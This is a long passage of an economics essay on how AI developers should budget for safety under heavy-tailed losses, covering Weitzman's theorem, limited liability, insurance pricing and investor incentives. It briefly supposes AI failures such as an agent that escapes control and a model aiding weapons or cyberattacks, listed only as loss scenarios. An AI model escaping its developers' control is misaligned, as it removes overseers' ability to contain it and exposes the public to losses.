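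The measurement is useful but is a weak test of the theorem, because each collapse happened in one country while the rest of the world went on trading and sending aid. The sample contains no global catastrophe, which is the gap in experience that worried Weitzman. The figure for the worst collapses is also less reassuring than the representative one, since it implies a threshold of about 3.4 for η, and economists use values of up to 4.

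For a developer, the most useful objection to the theorem is that it does not include the effect of any policy. An infinite expected loss does not show how much of that loss a given measure would remove. If no affordable measure could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on stopping the others. Likewise, if a safeguard fails in the most extreme cases, those cases add nothing to its benefit in the first-order condition.

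Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the distribution may be heavy-tailed but disputed that the value of an extra unit of consumption can be unlimited. He argued that this value can be very large but not infinite, and that any upper limit on it makes the expected benefit of a policy finite.

He then compared a Pareto distribution for warming, with α at 4/3, with a thin-tailed exponential one. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 20°C is 1.7% under the Pareto and 0.0045% under the exponential. With η at 2 and no limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption, the expected value of that unit is infinite under the Pareto and 13 times today's value under the exponential. If the value instead stops rising at any level of warming up to nearly 10°C, at which his model has about 90% of consumption gone, the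 thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending. It puts more probability on outcomes that are bad but not apocalyptic, and those count for a lot once the value of an extra unit is capped in the apocalyptic ones.

Pindyck also pointed out that budgets are finite. If people would give up 10% of GDP to avoid each of 12 catastrophes considered alone, avoiding all of them would take 120% of GDP. A developer facing theft of its weights, an agent that escapes and a model that helps build a weapon has the same problem on a smaller scale, and cannot budget for each risk as if it were the only one.

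In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that his core ideas do not depend on his choice of mathematics. He observed that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives extreme results when disasters are included, then the moderate results also depend on a choice that nobody can check. The results also depend on how a model treats damage at high temperatures. When damage is treated as a separate loss of welfare instead of a percentage cut in consumption, the recommended limits on emissions are much stricter, even with no uncertainty.

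Nordhaus and Pindyck are right, I think the record shows, that nothing here obliges anyone to spend nearly everything.

A narrower version of Weitzman's argument survives. When data cannot determine the shape of the tail, the limits that make the answer finite become the most important numbers in the analysis, and people should debate them openly.

Nordhaus offers a practical test for whether a problem is of this kind. His example is a rule for how far from an earthquake fault people may build, recalculated for the 100-year earthquake, then the 1,000-year one, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the tail matters but the analysis still works, which he calls weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy, which he calls strong tail dominance. Varying the ceiling in the running example was the same test. It showed weak dominance at an α of 1.2 and strong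 dominance at 0.7.

### Other rules for choosing a budget

The simplest change for a developer that distrusts its estimate of the mean is to keep minimising spending plus expected loss, but to state the ceiling it assumes on losses and show the budget under several different ceilings. Readers can then see the crucial assumption, although it is no more likely to be true.

Another rule limits the probability of ruin. Suppose a loss above $100 billion would destroy the developer, and its board will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of that each year. When α is 1.2 and the developer spends nothing, the chance is about 1 in 4,100. Spending $100 million halves it to about 1 in 8,200, and the developer has to spend $145 million to meet the board's limit.

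The third rule uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. In the running example with no spending, CVaR is $4 billion if all accidents cost the same, $8.6 billion if α is 3 and $27 billion if α is 1.2. A developer could add a fraction of CVaR to the total it minimises, as a charge for exposure to very bad years. The table uses 5% of CVaR.

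| Rule | Every accident costs $4 billion | α = 3 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, no ceiling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss, $100 billion ceiling | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| At most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing over $100 billion | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| Expected loss plus 5% of CVaR | 100 | 159 | 330 |

(Best spending, in $ million a year. The third rule minimises spending plus expected loss among the budgets that meet the limit.)

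The rules agree on the budget when all accidents are the same size, but with a heavy tail their budgets range from $67 million to $330 million. The mean loss before any ceiling is the same in every case. The ceiling lowers the budget because it removes part of the tail, while the other two rules raise it because they give the tail extra weight.

The ruin rule treats a loss of $101 billion and one of $10 trillion as equally bad. That may suit shareholders, who lose everything either way, but not the people who bear the rest of the loss. The rule is also very sensitive to the limit set on the probability of ruin. Tightening that limit to 1 in 100,000 raises the required spending from $145 million to about $2.3 billion. CVaR accounts for how bad the worst years are, but this makes it infinite whenever the mean is, so at an α of 0.7 it also needs a ceiling on losses. At the same α, and with the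 smallest accident unchanged, the ruin rule gives a budget of about $2.9 billion without a ceiling.

The rules also favour different programmes. The shutdown and isolation measures that kept the loss from every accident below $31 billion would reduce the chance of ruin to zero without preventing any accidents, so a developer following the ruin rule should look for similar measures before it pays for general improvements. A developer unsure about the tail of its losses should probably compare the budgets from all three rules and find out which assumption causes the differences.

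### How heavy the measured tails are

Cyber losses are the closest thing to AI losses for which researchers have measured tails. A common method, the Hill estimator, takes the largest losses in a dataset, often the top 1% to 5%, and averages the logarithm of each loss's ratio to the smallest loss in that group. The estimate of α is one divided by that average, so an average of 1.5 gives an α of about 0.67. Researchers can also choose a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it.

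Chen and Wang's review cites two studies by Martin Eling and co-authors that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applies the Hill estimator to monetary losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020. It also finds values below 1, and concludes that the losses generally have an infinite mean across business sectors and kinds of risk. Chen and Wang report similar estimates outside cyber, with 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight banking estimates were below 1, though only two were significantly below 1.

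If cyber losses have an α below 1, a firm cannot use their historical average to estimate the mean. Estimates of α call for some caution, however, because large losses are more likely to become public than small ones, which can make a tail look heavier than it is. The estimates also describe only the range of losses in the data, and the tail could thin out beyond it.

Published figures are also easy to misread. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) gives a "Pareto index" of 0.1862 for 9,015 cyber losses from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database. If that number is α, the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. But the paper uses it for the generalised Pareto distribution, whose usual shape parameter is 1/α. On that reading, α is about 5.4 and the mean is finite. Anyone using the figure to set a budget would need to know which reading is correct.

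There is much less evidence for AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think that the upper bound of incident severity is rising. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025. They add that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many customers at once. Those losses would add up to a single very large one, which is a good reason to expect a heavy tail but doesn't measure it. A few striking cases show that severe harm happens, but not how quickly the probability of harm falls as its size increases.

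Trout and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a catastrophe does around $100 billion in direct damage and could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown. They do not derive this scenario from past AI losses.

The incidents of 2026 do not supply the missing data, because most of them, including the Hugging Face break-in, have no public loss figure. Even a decent dataset would leave the tail index, α, very uncertain. The standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of large losses used. With 20 large losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.7, so the developer could not tell whether the mean was finite.

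The tail indices of 1.2 and 0.7 in the running example are therefore assumptions when applied to AI. Cyber data make them plausible, especially for intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, but those data mostly describe human attackers and the losses of individual victims. An AI developer's losses could have a heavier tail if one faulty model fails everywhere at once, or a lighter one if containment works. The chance of an extreme loss depends heavily on the tail index, α. With the mean fixed at $4 billion per accident and no safety spending, the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion is about 1 in 4,100 if α is 1.2 and about 1 in 530,000 if α is 3.

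## Why a developer counts only part of the loss

The developer in the running example pays for all the damage its accidents do. A real company cannot pay more than it owns, so once an accident has bankrupted it, any further damage costs it nothing. Someone who could owe more in damages than they can pay is *judgment-proof*. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough.

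### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how limited assets change behaviour. A person with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid an accident that does $100,000 of harm as one that does $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility might build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

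In the simplest version of the running example, where every accident costs $4 billion, a developer with at least $4 billion in assets does best to spend $100 million a year on safety. With $3 billion it would spend $73 million, with $2 billion it would spend $41 million, and with $1 billion or less it would spend nothing. Shavell proved the general result that care is zero below a certain level of assets and rises with assets above it.

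These figures assume strict liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than due care. Shavell found that negligence gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because enough care removes the liability. If a court set due care at $100 million, the developer with $2 billion could spend that and owe nothing. This would be cheaper than spending $41 million and facing another $141 million in expected damages.

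But the court would need to know the right level of care, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. MacMinn also points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) that Shavell treats care as a non-monetary cost. AI developers spend mostly money and computing power on safety, so the advantage of a negligence rule may not carry over to them.

When care costs money, a small opposing effect encourages developers to spend more on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a result by the economist T. Randolph Beard. A firm that might go bankrupt pays for safety partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, so safety costs the firm less. The discount depends on the chance of bankruptcy. If that chance is 1 in 4,100 a year, as in the last section's example of losses above $100 billion, the discount is about a fortieth of a cent per dollar spent on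 safety.

### The uncounted share under a heavy tail

If losses follow a Pareto distribution, we can calculate the share of the expected loss that a developer under strict liability ignores. Let W be the developer's assets, m the smallest possible loss and α the tail index, with α above 1.

1. The average loss is the sum, over every possible dollar of loss, of the probability that the loss gets that far.
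2. The developer stops counting at W. It therefore leaves out the sum of (m/x)^α over all x above W, which comes to m^α·W^(1 − α)/(α − 1).
3. The whole average is αm/(α − 1). Dividing the omitted part by this gives the uncounted share:

(1/α)(W/m)^(1 − α)

Now suppose the smallest loss is $1 million, so that the calculation includes ordinary incidents as well as disasters, and the developer has $100 billion. W/m is 100,000. The total expected loss is still $400 million a year, but it now comes from many incidents, nearly all of them small. The cap on the developer's loss applies to each incident separately.

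| Tail index α | Incidents a year | Share uncounted with $100 billion | Best private spending | Share uncounted with $800 billion | Best private spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 133 | 0.2% | $100 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| 1.2 | 67 | 8% | $91 million | 6% | $94 million |
| 1.05 | 19 | 54% | $36 million | 48% | $44 million |

At an α of 1.5, a developer's limited assets hardly change how much it is optimal for it to spend. At 1.05, they cut that amount by almost two-thirds. Greater wealth does little to restore it, since a developer eight times as rich would still ignore nearly half the expected loss.

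The result also depends on how small the smallest losses are. In the last section's version with an α of 1.2, where the smallest loss was $667 million, a developer with $100 billion in assets leaves out 31% of the expected loss. Best private spending is then $67 million, the same as when losses are assumed never to exceed $100 billion. That assumption may be a mistake for an analyst, but a developer with $100 billion would be correct to use the same limit when calculating its own interest.

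A heavier tail can therefore make things much worse for society without changing what the developer spends. If α in the second row of the table stays at 1.2 for losses up to $100 billion but drops to 1.05 beyond that, society's expected loss rises from $400 million to $500 million a year, and the spending that would be best for everyone rises from $100 million to $124 million. The developer still spends $91 million, because it would already lose everything in any accident above $100 billion. If α fell to 1 beyond that point, society's expected loss would be infinite, but the developer's budget would be the same.

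Limited assets also distort the choice between safeguards. A developer with $100 billion would count only $32 million of the $155 million a year that isolation saved in the last section, but $28 million of the $40 million that quality control saved. Isolation saves society almost four times as much, yet the developer would choose quality control if isolation cost slightly more.

### A $5 trillion cyberattack

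Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, imagined someone using an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic, which Ball took to be worth $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage. He concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such catastrophes if doing so is costly now. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

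In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) set the most that the company in this example, worth $800 billion, could lose at $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company.

Baker then assumed that each dollar of safety spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The company would spend $13.3 million, which leaves society with an expected loss of about $108 million. (Baker gives $122 million, apparently because he adds the spending.) The best amount for society would be $35.2 million, which would leave an expected loss of $8.7 million. The company spends 38% of that amount even though it counts only 8% of the loss, because the first dollars reduce the loss so much that even 8% of the reduction is more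 than they cost. Safety spending may be less productive than Baker assumed. With the function in the running example, a developer that counted 8% of a $400 million expected loss would spend nothing.

Ball's company counts 8% of the loss, while the developer in the table with an α of 1.2 counts 92%. These results are compatible because most of the expected loss in the table comes from incidents the developer can pay for, whereas the loss from Ball's attack is far more than any company can pay. A developer could therefore count nearly all of its total expected loss and still have very little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

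It is less clear how judgment-proof the largest developers are in practice. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, finds little evidence of the problem at major AI developers and thinks other distortions matter more. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently bad catastrophe. He compares the $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina with the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

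Much of this disagreement is about the size of the accident. Trout calls an accident catastrophic if it costs more than $100 million, an amount that a company worth hundreds of billions can pay. Such a company might just survive a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's, but not one as large as a pandemic's. Trout is probably right about most of the accidents that developers will face, and Friedman is probably right about the ones that could dominate the expected loss.

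Bankruptcy also costs a firm's owners its future profits, which Shavell's model leaves out. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that the prospect of losing those profits can raise or lower safety spending. If damages are the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the firm spends more on safety in order to survive, sometimes more than a fully solvent firm would. If poor profits are the more likely cause, safety spending itself makes bankruptcy more likely, and the firm spends even less than the judgment-proof model predicts. Studies of other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin operating margins. An AI developer that relies on investors to cover its losses could easily be in the same position.

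### Harms that never become claims

A developer that could afford the damages still avoids them if nobody can show that it caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from the inability to pay; earlier writers had treated the two as the same. When losses are heavy-tailed, limited assets let the developer ignore only the part of a very large loss that exceeds those assets, whereas a low chance of detection also reduces what it expects to pay for small losses. In the running example, the amount the developer is best off spending on safety and security falls from $100 million to $41 million if it expects to pay for only half of its accidents, whatever their size, and to zero if it expects to pay for only a quarter.

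Tracing harm to an AI developer can be hard, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable for many of the harms that could arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be difficult to establish which agent caused them. Larger accidents attract better investigations, so they are probably easier to trace, unless they are so large that investigators and courts no longer exist.

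Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who studies liability for AI, describes some harms as "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). These include human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, and any disaster that stops the legal system from working. He also includes harms that leave the courts intact but that no company or plausible insurance policy could pay for, such as the deaths of a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would be $1 trillion. So a developer's liability rises with the size of the accident until it reaches everything the company has, stays there for larger accidents, and drops to zero for the very worst outcomes.

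Extinction would also deprive future generations of their lives, and they cannot sue, vote or buy anything today. Andrew Leigh, an Australian assistant minister, argues in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that because extinction would destroy all future welfare, even a small probability of it deserves attention, but existing institutions are likely to underinvest in reducing that probability. He says this is partly because every country benefits when one of them lowers the risk, so each can leave the expense to others. The same reasoning applies to companies.

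When someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses a trade secret, but the victims of any later attacks by the thief bear the cost of those attacks. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that hackers need only one effective way in to cause billions of dollars in damage. A court might well blame the thief rather than the developer that failed to stop the theft.

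Suppose there is a 5% yearly chance of a theft that would cost the developer $2 billion and its victims $20 billion, and the developer isn't liable for the victims' losses. If security spending works as in the running example, the developer's own expected loss of $100 million is only just too small to justify any spending. Counting everyone's losses would justify $232 million. The gap may widen as a model ages, because a developer that has replaced a model with a better one has less commercial reason to guard the old weights, even though they may still be good enough to use in an attack.

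### Research that rivals can copy

Safety spending can also help people who did not pay for it. Friedman points out that one company's use of an alignment tool doesn't limit anyone else's, and that rivals can often copy such a tool or work out how it was made. The developer therefore pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a tool costs $60 million to develop and would reduce expected losses by $20 million for each of five developers. The total benefit would be $100 million, but a developer that built the tool alone would spend more than it saved.

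Trout adds that safety research is mostly a fixed cost, which a company pays before it knows how much it will sell. When more companies share a market, each has fewer sales to spread that cost over. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

Copying affects some kinds of safety spending much more than others. A company that improves its own access controls keeps most of the security benefit, but a general method for detecting deception in models would help every developer. Even developers with ample assets are therefore likely to spend too little on research that could reduce the worst risks across the industry.

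### Expected rescue and optimism

Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, and expecting a rescue weakens the reason to take care. Economists call this effect *charity hazard*, and Trout includes it in his list of distortions. His examples include the banks that were too big to fail in 2008. The United States also backs private terrorism insurance and charges roughly flat rates for that backing instead of rates based on risk, and there is evidence that this has made insurers less careful. It phased out a similar guarantee for nuclear operators because of the same concern.

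Expecting a government rescue may change an AI developer's calculation only slightly. If the government limited the developer's loss to $50 billion per accident, half of its assets, the uncounted share at an α of 1.05 would rise only from 54% to 55%, because the developer was already ignoring most of the tail. Rescue could matter more for a company that would otherwise be careful in order to survive, because it would protect the future profits the company was being careful to keep.

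Even a developer that expected to pay for the whole loss could spend too little if it misjudged the risk. Trout distinguishes optimists, who estimate the average risk correctly but think their own is lower, from myopic people, who underestimate the average itself. In the running example, a founder who believes the yearly chance of an accident is 5% rather than 10% will spend $41 million, the same as a founder who expects to pay for only half of the accidents.

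People often round very small probabilities down to zero. They might prepare sensibly for a fairly common accident but ignore a very rare one that would do far more harm. Managers also tend to stay in a post for only a few years, so a disaster they fail to prevent will probably happen under someone else.

Most research on these biases concerns consumers, although some studies find them in managers too. Trout expects them to be stronger in young industries that have not yet had a catastrophe, and points to the number of venture-backed AI startups. Selection could make this worse, because if several founders assess the same dangerous project, the one who goes ahead is probably the one who most underestimated the danger.

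### What pushes the other way

Developers spend money on reducing risks even when they could never pay for the damage. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If developers responded only to their limited liability, we would expect them to take much less interest in such risks. However, the frameworks do not show how much the companies spend or whether they would keep spending if the cost rose.

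Reputation is probably one reason companies spend on safety. A company can lose customers and investors after an accident even if it owes little or nothing in damages, so reputation can make it count a moderate loss more than once. Trout reports that reputation tends to make products safer, though less so when there are many competitors. It protects people who are not customers less, because they have no business to take elsewhere. Like liability, it also adds no incentive beyond the point where a company loses everything. If a $500 billion accident would wipe out the company, neither gives it more reason to prevent a $5 trillion one.

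A serious accident could also damage every developer at once. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, and thinks an AI equivalent could devastate the industry. Each developer has a reason to prevent such an accident, but only in proportion to its own share of the damage. If an accident cost five equal developers a total of $500 billion, the one that caused it would count at most its own $100 billion. If the accident would bankrupt that developer anyway, the damage to the industry gives it no further reason to prevent it.

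Employees can push a developer to count losses further into the tail, because many of them worry about the catastrophe itself rather than its cost to their employer. They also see problems that outsiders cannot, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. But their influence is limited by how much the company would suffer if they left, and employees who own shares have the same financial reasons as the founders to be reluctant to accept delay.

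Founders' personal exposure covers even the worst outcome, since they and their families would die in an extinction like everyone else. This incentive is real but small compared with what is at stake. A founder who would pay $10 million to lower their own chance of death by one percentage point would value a measure that reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 at $100,000. If each of the world's eight billion people valued their survival at a thousandth as much, the measure would be worth $800 billion to them in total.

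Some founders care about far more than their own survival. Friedman notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25% and has publicly called for work to reduce the risk of extinction. But founders who fear a catastrophe can still see little point in slowing down if they believe the technology is coming anyway. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots out of fear of what they might become, then decided that they were coming whether he took part or not.

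## Which risks markets price and which they miss

Markets can make a developer pay for risk even if it never pays damages. Customers may pay less for a model that causes them trouble, insurers may charge more to cover it, and investors may want a higher return. If these costs matched the expected harm, the developer would have good reason to spend on safety. Such a match seems more likely for common, moderate losses than for the rare, enormous ones that may make up most of the total.

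### What customers pay for

Many of a developer's customers are companies that build their own products on its model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider bears none of these costs directly. Events happen in this order:

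1. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take it all.

A firm's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as n grows. When β is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable cost. This is the same kind of curve as Gordon and Loeb's first breach function, although it comes from research on how AI models improve with data. A firm's own data counts for more in n than the provider's because it fits the firm's work better.

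Competition gives each firm a strong reason to collect safety data. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take bookings from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a booking moves from one agency to another. Suppose there are five firms and β is 1. If their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for 53% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profits. If the products are closer substitutes, at 0.8, the excess is 91%.

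This is overinvestment only from the industry's point of view. Consumers also gain when accident costs fall, because firms sell more at lower prices. When those gains are included, the five firms aim about 3% too low in the first case and 9% too high in the second. Neither figure includes the direct harm to a traveller who got bad advice, so some of the apparent excess may be justified.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. It can charge more for a safer model, but it negotiates the price after it has invested, and each firm bargains to keep part of the gain. If the provider receives half of what its customers save, it has half the incentive to invest, like a developer that expects to pay for only half of its accidents.

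The effect of this shortfall depends on how the firms respond. While they are still adding their own data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so safety doesn't suffer. But money is wasted, because five firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once. Suppose x units of the provider's data are worth only √x units of a firm's own data. A provider that keeps half of the gain would then collect about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would be willing to pay for the rest together, but each negotiates alone.

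If there are many firms, the provider may invest so much in safety that the firms add nothing, and its investment alone then determines how safe the products are. The provider may still invest too little, but competition among the firms also raises what they will pay for safety, which can offset some or all of the shortfall.

Tsoy also finds that moving part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider would not change safety investment, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees. This result depends on the firms already paying for the harm. A liability for harms that nobody was paying for would be a new cost. It would raise safety investment if training could prevent most of those harms, but otherwise it could lower investment by making the whole business less profitable.

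The result is encouraging about routine chatbot errors but provides very little evidence about disasters, because Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, whose number rises in proportion to use and falls smoothly with more training data. A travel agency can notice that its chatbot gives bad advice every week, but it cannot tell whether the yearly chance that the same AI model helps someone attack a hospital is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Even if it could, it would have little commercial reason to pay for the lower risk.

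That leaves a large gap when losses have a heavy tail. With a tail index of 1.2, the smallest 95% of accidents in the running example account for only 39% of the expected loss. If customers charged the developer in full for those accidents and nothing for the rest, the developer would spend about $25 million on safety and security, a quarter of the best amount.

### How an insurer builds a premium

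Because insurers have agreed to pay for rare losses, they have a reason to study them that most customers lack. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents. The insurer multiplies the average cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use to get the expected loss. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry the system works in and the danger that one fault will hit many policyholders at once. Finally, it divides by one minus its profit margin.

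Suppose a company's agents handle 5 million conversations a year, and one in a million leads to a $100,000 claim. The expected loss is $500,000. If the insurer raises that by 20% for weak safeguards, then by 50% because the agents give financial advice, then by 10% for shared faults, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is $1.1 million. A competitor with better safeguards would pay less, which gives the company a reason to improve its own.

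Insurers have few past claims to work from, and the technology changes faster than claims data accumulates. Trout and colleagues suggest using tests to make up for the missing data. Running an agent through realistic tasks shows how often it fails, and deliberately trying to break it shows how bad a failure can be. Unlike an industry average, these tests apply to the particular system being insured. They will be least useful for the worst accidents, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a few thousand simulated ones.

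The people making these proposals have a commercial interest in them. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon. Their forecast that businesses will be able to buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 therefore deserves some scepticism. Their warnings about why the market might fail are easier to trust because they go against that interest.

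An insurer must hold enough capital to pay claims in a very bad year, and the investors who supply that capital want a return on it. Customers pay for that return through their premiums, and how much they pay for it depends heavily on whether losses arrive separately or together.

A hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. It holds enough money to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200. Investors supply the part of that money that premiums do not cover, and they want a 10% annual return on it.

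| | Failures are independent | One fault hits all 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per company | $108,000 | $1 million |

Expected claims are the same whether or not the companies share a fault, but the premium is more than nine times higher when they do. At $1 million a year, a company would pay as much in ten years as the accident would cost, so most would do better to save the money instead. An insurer could reduce the premium by using the same reserves to back other business, such as earthquake insurance, because an earthquake is unlikely to happen in the same year as an AI model failure. Sharing reserves this way helps much more with a $10 billion loss than with one that exhausts the reserves of the whole insurance industry.

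A heavy tail can cause a similar problem even when failures are independent. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, doubling the number of policies multiplies the claims in a very bad year by about 2^(1/α). At an α of 1.2 the multiple is 1.8, so each policy needs less capital than before. At 0.7 it is 2.7, so each policy needs about 35% more, and adding customers makes the insurer less safe, whereas growth normally makes it safer.

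AI incidents may be becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. An analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company found that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues admit that the data are noisy. If the decline is real and the worst incidents are still becoming more severe, insurers need more capital to cover their customers even though the typical customer is getting safer.

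In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. The extra premiums may well cover the cost of independent failures, but they are unlikely to cover the losses in the second column of the table.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

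Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. An insurer may have to pay under a cyber or professional liability policy when an agent leaks data or gives harmful advice, even though it never asked about the agent. The risk is insured but not priced, because a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one.

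Insurers have started to remove AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued endorsements that have let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition is so broad that it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that writes text from an agent that moves money, and an exclusion protects the insurer without rewarding anyone for being careful.

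A few insurers and specialist agencies now sell explicit AI cover. Some of it is added to existing policies, often with a low limit on AI claims. Standalone policies cover invented answers, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. They estimate that the largest corporate users will need limits 10 to 100 times higher.

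A $50 million limit would cover only 1.25% of a $4 billion loss in the running example. An insurer with that limit has no more financial reason to prevent the other $3.95 billion in losses than a developer with no assets left. Premium discounts are also small compared with the cost of a large safety programme. Cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections. If a $50 million policy cost $2.5 million a year, a 25% discount would save the developer $625,000. That might pay for some extra testing, but it would hardly influence a decision about a $100 million safety programme.

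Insurance coverage is weakest for the losses that depend most on the developer's own decisions. Because so many businesses rely on the same few models, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the models themselves. This is sensible for the insurers, but it means that customers' insurers would have little reason to ask whether the developer trained its model carefully. The exclusion may also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's setup caused a loss.

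Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, they put US losses from the 11 September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Unless the law requires insurance, a developer that can't find cover goes ahead without it. The people it might harm then bear the risk, and there is no premium to indicate how large that risk is.

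### What investors charge for

Investors may charge a risky developer more because they lose money if an accident ruins it, but the extra charge is small when ruin is unlikely. The developer in the running example has a 1-in-4,100 chance of ruin each year if it spends nothing on safety. Lenders who would then lose everything need an extra 0.024 percentage points of interest to cover that risk, which comes to $12 million a year on $50 billion of debt. Spending $100 million on safety would halve the risk but save the developer only $6 million in interest.

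Lenders and shareholders also count only their own losses. Even perfectly informed shareholders would ignore most of the damage from the $5 trillion cyberattack Dean Ball describes, unless it hurt other companies they owned shares in.

Some economists have looked at interest rates instead, because these should respond to what people expect for the whole economy. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die before they can spend the money, so either belief should raise the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. In a standard model, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises this rate by one to two percentage points, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about one.

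*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, concludes from low long-term real interest rates that markets did not expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. Because either expectation would raise rates, this method cannot isolate the risk of extinction. High rates alone would not have shown whether investors were hopeful or frightened.

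In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this is consistent with investors becoming less optimistic about growth, or coming to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. But the study covered few releases, and many other things affect bond yields over a few weeks.

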